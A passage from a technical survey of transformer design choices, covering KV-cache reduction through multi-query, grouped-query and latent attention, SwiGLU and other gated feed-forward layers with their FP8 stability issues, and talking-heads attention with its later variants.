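To run a large model on several chips at once, developers commonly divide the attention heads among them. Multi-head attention divides easily because each chip stores only the keys and values of its own heads. In multi-query attention, all heads share the same keys and values, so every chip stores a full copy.

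This removes much of multi-query attention's advantage over GQA. If eight chips share the 80-layer model from the earlier example, each one holds the entire 5.4 GB multi-query cache. With GQA in eight groups, each chip holds one group's keys and values, which take up an eighth of 43 GB, or also 5.4 GB. GQA uses no more memory per chip in this arrangement, and its quality is better. Zadouri and colleagues give the general rule that chips hold no duplicate keys and values as long as there are at least as many key-value heads as chips.

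A service with many simultaneous users can avoid the copies by dividing the cache by user instead of by head. Each chip then stores the complete caches for some users, which restores multi-query attention's eightfold advantage but adds data traffic between chips. Dividing by user does not help when the chips are working on a single long text.

### Multi-head latent attention

In 2024, DeepSeek introduced another way to shrink the cache, called multi-head latent attention (MLA). It compresses each token's vector into a shorter one, the latent, and caches only that. Each head $i$ has its own matrices $U_i$ and $P_i$, which turn the latent $c_s$ of token $s$ into the key $U_i c_s$ and the value $P_i c_s$.

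Computing all these keys and values again at every step would be expensive, but generation can skip it. The score for a query $q_i$ is

$$q_i^{\top}(U_i c_s) = (U_i^{\top} q_i)^{\top} c_s$$

so the model can multiply the query by $U_i^{\top}$ once and compare the result directly with every cached latent. The same works for the values. With attention weights $a_s$,

$$\sum_s a_s P_i c_s = P_i \sum_s a_s c_s$$

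which means the model can average the latents first and apply $P_i$ afterwards. All heads now read the same vectors, as in multi-query attention, and each vector serves as both key and value. The chip gets two uses out of every number it loads, so Zadouri and colleagues put MLA at about $2h$ operations per byte, twice the figure for multi-query attention.

Many current models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key through angles that depend on the position. A rotation between $U_i$ and the query would prevent the shortcut, so MLA stores position information in a short additional key.

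The latent that Zadouri and colleagues describe is four times as long as an ordinary head's key. In the 80-layer example, it would have 512 numbers, and the cache would be about 11 GB, not counting the positional keys. GQA with two groups needs the same amount because it stores two keys and two values of 128 numbers each.

Proponents argue that MLA is more expressive than GQA at equal cache size, meaning that it can represent more attention patterns. This is true, apart from the handling of position. MLA can reproduce any GQA layer exactly, with the same cache size, if the latent is the concatenation of all the layer's keys and values, $U_i$ picks out the key for head $i$'s group, and $P_i$ picks out the value. GQA cannot reproduce every MLA layer, because all the heads in a GQA group must use the same key, while MLA lets each head form its own key from the whole latent.

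A more expressive layer does not necessarily learn better. When Zadouri and colleagues trained models with 1.47 billion parameters, perplexity was 10.25 with MLA and 10.20 with GQA. The gap is too small to favor either design. A direct test of the claim would require matching the cache sizes. MLA also has the same problem as multi-query attention when run on several chips, because each chip needs the full latent. Zadouri and colleagues propose splitting the latent into two shorter ones, each serving half of the heads. This version reached a perplexity of 10.21 and had up to twice the throughput in their serving tests.

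### From PaLM to DeepSeek-V4

Google used multi-query attention in PaLM in 2022, and Shazeer co-wrote the PaLM paper. Ainslie and colleagues noted a year later that many other models, including T5 and Meta's first LLaMA, still used multi-head attention.

Shazeer's own company, Character.AI, used it in every layer. It described its system in a June 2024 engineering post, which Park (2024), in *Character.AI*, reproduces. At the time the service handled more than 20,000 requests per second, which the company put at about a fifth of Google Search's volume. Three changes reduced the cache:

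- Multi-query attention made it eight times smaller than the GQA used in most open models.
- Five out of six layers attended only to the latest 1,024 tokens.
- Neighboring layers shared the same keys and values, which saved another factor of two to three.

The company reported a total reduction of more than 20 times with no loss of quality. The attention window helps only in texts longer than 1,024 tokens. The other two changes together already give a reduction of 16 to 24 times, so the total for long conversations should have been considerably higher.

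The small cache also made it practical to store conversations between messages. A typical new message followed 180 earlier ones, and recomputing their keys and values each time would have taken a lot of computation. The system kept these in the server's ordinary memory, sent the user's next message to the same server and reused the longest matching part of the conversation. Each server could hold thousands of conversations. Character.AI said its serving costs had fallen by a factor of 33 since late 2022, though that figure covers all its improvements, including 8-bit arithmetic.

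A later account, Ellis's *Character.AI's Kaiju* (2025), was less positive about quality. It reports that the company acknowledged multi-query attention can lower scores on some general benchmarks, but considered the savings worth it for its purposes. That is plausible for a chat service with long conversations and many users. Outside research has supported the other two changes. *Inference-Friendly Models With MixAttention* (Rajput, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) found that combining attention windows with sharing across layers saved memory and time without hurting performance. By September 2026 Character.AI was adapting open models for its products, including chat, according to its post *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026). The company has since gone bankrupt, according to an October report, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré,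 2026).

Most other developers of open models chose GQA. It was still common enough in 2026 that DeepSeek used GQA with eight groups as the baseline for DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4 itself returned to a more extreme form of multi-query attention. It merges the cache entries of several neighboring tokens into one vector, which all heads use as both key and value. The heads share these entries from the start, whereas MLA trains with separate keys and values for each head and becomes a form of multi-query attention only through the algebraic shortcut.

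The model alternates between two kinds of attention layer. Compressed sparse attention merges small blocks of tokens and selects a limited number of the merged entries for each query. Heavily compressed attention merges much larger blocks and reads all the resulting entries. Both keep a short window of recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words tend to matter most.

When one vector serves as both key and value, the rotation that marks a token's position in its key also ends up in the value, so the output would depend on absolute positions in the text. DeepSeek corrects this by rotating the output back by the current token's position, which leaves only relative distances. It also normalizes the queries and the shared entries before comparing them, which keeps the scores from growing too large and may make training more stable. This precaution is relevant because of the failures Ainslie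 and colleagues saw in T5.

For a text of one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4's cache is about 2% of the size of the GQA baseline's. The baseline stores 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, and 2% of that is roughly 80 bytes. Sharing among heads accounts for only part of the saving, and merging tokens accounts for much of the rest. Lower numerical precision nearly halves the cache.

The next model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), went further. It drops heavily compressed attention. The first two layers have only the window of recent tokens, and the rest also use a simplified version of compressed sparse attention. Each layer still has its own queries and window, but many layers reuse the compressed entries of an earlier layer. Each entry is still a single vector of 512 numbers that combines key and value, so the heads still appear to share them. The model now has all three of Character.AI's 2024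 savings, plus token merging and four-bit storage. Apart from the recent-token windows, which do not grow with the text, its cache takes 890 bytes per token across all layers, or about 0.12 GB for the 131,072-token text from the earlier example.

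## GLU variants and talking-heads attention: better quality at a similar size

### The shared test model

Shazeer tested both ideas from early 2020 on the base size of T5. This model has an encoder and a decoder with 12 layers each, token vectors of 768 numbers, a feed-forward hidden layer of 3,072 and 12 attention heads of size 64. It learns to fill in short spans, three tokens long on average, removed from the text of a collection of web pages called C4. A full run took 524,288 steps with Adafactor as the optimizer. Each step covered 128 examples, with 512 input tokens and 114 output tokens per example, for a total of about 42 billion tokens over the run.

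Shazeer mainly measured log-perplexity on text from C4 that the models had not seen. He trained each design once at full length and four times at an eighth of the length, to see how much identical runs differ. The standard deviation across each design's short runs was usually 0.01 or less. He then fine-tuned the fully trained models on a mixture of question-answering and language-understanding tasks.

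Both papers appear to use the same unmodified baseline. Its full-length scores are nearly identical, at 1.677 and 1.678, but its short-run averages differ more, at 1.997 and 1.982, so small differences between the two papers' results mean little.

### Gated feed-forward layers

T5's feed-forward layer has no bias vectors, so it computes $\max(0, xW_1)\,W_2$. Before 2020, researchers mostly tried to improve this layer by replacing ReLU, the $\max(0, \cdot)$ step, with a smoother function such as GELU or Swish. GELU is $x\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Swish is $x\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid. Both are close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones.

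Yann Dauphin and colleagues took another approach in 2016 with the gated linear unit (GLU), which multiplies the input by two matrices, $W$ and $V$, and combines the results:

$$\mathrm{GLU}(x) = \sigma(xW) \otimes xV$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying entry by entry. The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so each entry of $\sigma(xW)$ works as a gate that sets how much of the matching entry of $xV$ gets through. Shazeer put this unit into the transformer's feed-forward layer and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. ReLU gives ReGLU, GELU gives GEGLU and Swish gives SwiGLU, so the complete SwiGLU layer is

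$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2$$

He also tested a bilinear version, which has no such function and simply multiplies $xW$ by $xV$.

To offset the gated layer's third matrix, Shazeer cut the hidden layer to two-thirds of its width, from 3,072 to 2,048. Two matrices of 768 by 3,072 have 4,718,592 parameters in total, as do three of 768 by 2,048, and the amount of computation is about the same.

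| Layer | Hidden vector | Log-perplexity, short runs | Log-perplexity, full run | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (baseline) | $\max(0, xW_1)$ | 1.997 | 1.677 | 72.76 |
| GELU | $\mathrm{GELU}(xW_1)$ | 1.983 | 1.679 | 72.98 |
| Swish | $\mathrm{Swish}(xW_1)$ | 1.994 | 1.683 | 72.40 |
| GLU | $\sigma(xW) \otimes xV$ | 1.982 | 1.663 | 73.95 |
| Bilinear | $xW \otimes xV$ | 1.960 | 1.648 | 73.81 |
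| ReGLU | $\max(0, xW) \otimes xV$ | 1.953 | 1.645 | 73.66 |
| SwiGLU | $\mathrm{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV$ | 1.944 | 1.636 | 74.56 |
| GEGLU | $\mathrm{GELU}(xW) \otimes xV$ | 1.942 | 1.633 | 73.96 |

Most of the gain comes from multiplying two projections of the input. Changing ReLU to GELU or Swish did not help in the full runs, while the bilinear layer lowered log-perplexity by 0.029. Applying GELU to one of the projections brought the total reduction to 0.044. The product of two projections contains products of pairs of input numbers, so a single hidden unit can respond to two features occurring together, whereas a ReLU unit can only apply a threshold to a weighted sum.

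Each full-length score comes from a single run, so the ranking of SwiGLU and GEGLU is uncertain. The evidence that gating helps is much stronger. In the short runs, SwiGLU beat ReLU by 0.053, at least five times the standard deviation of either design. All five gated layers also beat all three ungated ones on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, although the results on the older GLUE tests were less consistent.

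A larger Google study confirmed the result a year later. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung et al., 2021) tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer and found that most brought no meaningful improvement, with gating among the exceptions. Final log-perplexity was 1.838 with ReLU, 1.798 with the bilinear layer, 1.792 with GEGLU and 1.789 with SwiGLU, and training speed barely changed. SwiGLU also raised a translation model's BLEU score from 26.6 to 27.0 when the model was trained from scratch.

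The study was not independent, however, because Shazeer was a co-author and the team used the T5 code. Narang and colleagues noted that many of the successful changes were either very simple or came from that codebase.

### Why gating helps

Shazeer did not try to explain the improvement. His paper ends: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, propose that gating makes training faster. Their analysis uses a matrix $K$ whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the gradients of the model's output on training examples $i$ and $j$. A large entry means a training step on one example also changes the prediction for the other.

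In a very wide network, the training error splits into components along the eigenvectors of $K$. With step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the component for eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The largest eigenvalue limits how big $\eta$ can be before training diverges, and the smallest determines how long the last part of the error takes to disappear. Training is faster when the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is small.

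For a network with two layers, Lyu and colleagues show that adding a gate changes the matrix to approximately

$$\tilde K_{ij} \approx K_{ij}\,\frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{d}$$

where $d$ is the length of the input vectors. If the inputs are random vectors of independent standard normal numbers, the added factor is close to 1 when $i = j$. For two different examples it is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.04 for vectors of 768 numbers. The gate therefore reduces the interference between examples. With $n$ examples, the condition number grows as $n/d$ without a gate and as $n/d^2$ with one.

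The experiments partly support the theory. Adding gates lowered the measured condition number in a vision transformer and in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In small networks, the ungated version learned faster at first, but the gated version later overtook it, as the theory predicts. At equal training error, gated and ungated models had about the same gap between training and test error, so gating seems to help models fit the training data rather than generalize better.

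The proof covers only two-layer networks with random inputs, and the vectors inside a trained transformer are far from random. The analysis also gives both networks the same width, so the gated one has more parameters. The width drops out of the final formula, but the theory doesn't predict the gain at equal parameter count, which is what Shazeer measured.

### SwiGLU becomes standard, with a weakness

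SwiGLU is now the usual choice in open models. In a comparison of model architectures last updated in April 2026, Raschka (2025) lists the switch from GELU to SwiGLU among the few real changes since GPT-2. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all use SwiGLU. It was easy to adopt because developers only have to change a few lines of code and the width of one layer.

SwiGLU can produce values too large for FP8, an 8-bit number format that developers use to speed up training. This problem emerged after Shazeer saw "no apparent computational drawbacks" in GLU variants. For large positive inputs, Swish is nearly equal to its input, so the output of SwiGLU can grow like a square. If corresponding entries of $xW$ and $xV$ are both 30, the hidden value is about 900, where a ReLU layer would give 30. According to *TWEO* (2025), a common version of FP8 covers only −448 to 448. Software can scale all the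 numbers down to fit, but then the small ones lose precision.

The problem can take a long time to show up. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) describes earlier work in which 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained in FP8 began to diverge after 200 billion tokens, with SwiGLU as a source of the extreme values. Shazeer's runs covered about a fifth as many tokens, at higher precision. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports that a rescaled variant called Smooth-SwiGLU stabilized FP8 runs that had diverged. It also cites evidence that outliers are amplified both by gated units in general and by the common practice of normalizing vectors before each layer.

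Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, replace Swish with a function that grows more slowly. For positive inputs it is

$$f(z) = z^{\,3/(\sqrt{z}+1)}\,\sigma(z)$$

When both projections are 30, PowLU's hidden value is about 145, compared with about 900 for SwiGLU. In models with 7.9 billion parameters, PowLU beat SwiGLU on 14 of 17 benchmarks, mostly by small margins. In smaller models the two had almost identical loss curves, so the argument for PowLU is mainly its stability. SwiGLU was stable at 16-bit precision, but in FP8 training it led to sudden jumps in the error, and capping its values only delayed them. PowLU was more stable in FP8, but Jiang and colleagues switched to the alternatives partway through training, so the experiment doesn't show how they compare when used from the start.

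Squared ReLU is a simpler alternative, with the hidden vector $\max(0, xW)^2$. It equals ReGLU with $V = W$, so the layer keeps a multiplication but needs only two matrices. Its output also grows quadratically, so it should be no safer in FP8.

### Mixing the attention heads

Ordinary attention heads work separately until a final matrix combines their outputs. Talking-heads attention mixes them at two earlier points. Let $S_j$ be the table of scores that head $j$ computes between all pairs of tokens, and $V_i$ the values of head $i$. Two small learned matrices, $L$ and $M$, combine the tables:

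$$A_i = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_j L_{ji}\,S_j\Big) \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \Big(\sum_j M_{ji}\,A_j\Big)V_i$$

The first sum mixes the scores before the softmax, and the second mixes the resulting weights. Suppose one head gives high scores to nouns and another gives high scores to recent tokens. Adding their scores produces a head that scores recent nouns highest. With 12 heads, $L$ and $M$ have 144 entries each, so they add only 288 parameters to an attention layer of 2.36 million.

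Zhenzhong Lan had the initial idea, according to a footnote in the paper. Shazeer devised the architecture, ran the T5 experiments and wrote most of the text.

The mixing overcomes a limit on what one head can compare. A head's score for two tokens with vectors $x$ and $y$ is $x\,W^Q_j (W^K_j)^{\top} y^{\top}$. The product of the two matrices has 768 rows and columns but a rank of at most 64, the length of a key, so the head compares the tokens in at most 64 directions. A weighted sum of 12 such products can reach the full rank of 768. The limit stays at 768 with 48 heads of size 16, so shorter keys should do less damage. The results fit this account:

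| Attention | Heads × size | Parameters per layer (millions) | Multiplications per layer (billions) | Log-perplexity | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 12 × 64 | 2.36 | 1.61 | 1.678 | 0.15 |
| Multi-head | 24 × 32 | 2.36 | 1.61 | 1.669 | 0.17 |
| Multi-head | 48 × 16 | 2.36 | 1.61 | 1.682 | 0.21 |
| Talking-heads | 12 × 64 | 2.36 | 1.69 | 1.641 | 0.18 |
| Talking-heads | 24 × 32 | 2.36 | 1.91 | 1.624 | 0.22 |
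| Talking-heads | 48 × 16 | 2.36 | 2.82 | 1.603 | 0.32 |
| Multi-head, doubled | 24 × 64 | 4.72 | 3.22 | 1.625 | 0.22 |

Multi-head attention got worse between 24 and 48 heads, while talking-heads attention kept improving. Both mixing steps contributed. With 24 heads, mixing only the scores gave 1.652 and mixing only the weights gave 1.636, compared with 1.624 for both.

Talking-heads attention improved quality but slowed training. With 12 heads, it needed 5% more multiplications in the attention layers, but each training step took 20% longer. With 24 heads, it reached the same log-perplexity as an ordinary model with twice the attention parameters, and both took 0.22 seconds per step, so talking heads made the model smaller without saving training time. SwiGLU gave a slightly larger improvement than talking-heads attention with 12 heads, with almost no loss of speed.

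Another result in the paper suggests that the mixing may not help most current language models. Shazeer and colleagues tried it in one type of attention layer at a time, with 24 heads. Ordinary attention scored 1.669. The mixing improved this to 1.655 in the encoder's self-attention and to 1.646 in the layers where the decoder attends to the encoder. In the decoder's self-attention, the only type that most current language models have, the score was 1.671, no better than ordinary attention. This is weak evidence, because the self-attention in T5's decoder covers at most 114 tokens of output while the encoder processes the input, whereas a decoder-only model handles both in the same layers.

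### Why head mixing is slow

AI chips are built to multiply large matrices, so multiplying by a 12 by 12 matrix leaves most of their arithmetic capacity unused. Shazeer and colleagues suggested either hardware that handles small matrices better or attention over fewer tokens.

Since 2022, developers have widely used FlashAttention, a program that computes exact attention without storing the full table of scores. As *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) explains, it divides the queries, keys and values into blocks, loads them into the chip's small, fast memory and adds each block's contribution to a running result. Its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the full table grows with the square of the length.

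Standard FlashAttention handles each head separately, but talking-heads attention needs the scores of all heads before it can finish any one. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Knocking-Heads Attention* that talking-heads attention therefore has to store the full tables of scores, which makes it incompatible with FlashAttention. For the T5 inputs of 512 tokens, one layer's tables take up about 6 MB at two bytes per score. For 131,072 tokens and 64 heads, they would take up 2.2 TB. A specialized program might avoid some of this storage by processing all heads together, but it would have to fit many more blocks into fast memory at once.

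### Later uses and revivals

One early use of talking-heads attention was to add diversity to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. Ensembles work best when their members make different mistakes. The messaging service WeChat entered a 2021 translation contest with an ensemble. In *WeChat Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT21*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that talking-heads models differed more from the others than any other variant they tried, with a slight loss of quality.

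More recent designs mix or adjust the queries, keys and values before attention begins, so that FlashAttention still works. The knocking-heads paper, which Lan co-wrote, applies the same small transformation to every head. At the start of training, this transformation leaves the vectors unchanged. In a model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, the method raised the average benchmark score by 1.26 points with less than 1% more computation. The error also jumped less often during training.

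The simplest version of knocking heads multiplies each head's vectors by a shared matrix. After training, developers can merge that matrix into the head's own matrices, which leaves an ordinary attention layer. The benefit must come from easier training, since the finished layer can't compute anything an ordinary one can't. A better version passes the values through a small sigmoid-gated layer, much like the original GLU. It lowered the loss by 0.024 in a smaller test, compared with 0.018 for the simple version.

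In *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take weighted sums of keys and of values across heads and normalize each head's output. They trained models with the architecture of a one-billion-parameter Llama on 500 billion tokens, and the average score over six benchmarks rose slightly, from 45.88 to 46.39. They also used the method to halve the KV cache of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored about two points lower on harder benchmarks after extensive retraining.

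Peng and colleagues found that without the normalization, their model performed almost exactly like an ordinary transformer. They treat this version as a modified form of talking-heads attention, but it is a poor test of the original because it mixes the heads' key matrices instead of their scores. A weighted sum of key matrices is another key matrix of the same size, so the rank of each head's comparison does not change. Mixing the scores can raise that rank.

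*Interleaved Head Attention* (Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving each head several sets of queries, keys and values, all learned mixtures of the original heads' vectors. The layer treats these sets as extra tokens, so with $P$ sets a text becomes $P$ times as long and each head can form up to $P^2$ attention patterns. Full attention over the longer text would take about $P^2$ times as much arithmetic, so the design limits attention to a window of nearby tokens. With the same total computation as ordinary attention, it scored 10 to 20% higher on a test of finding several facts in a long text. After fine-tuning for reasoning, it scored 5.8% higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2.8% higher on the harder MATH-500.
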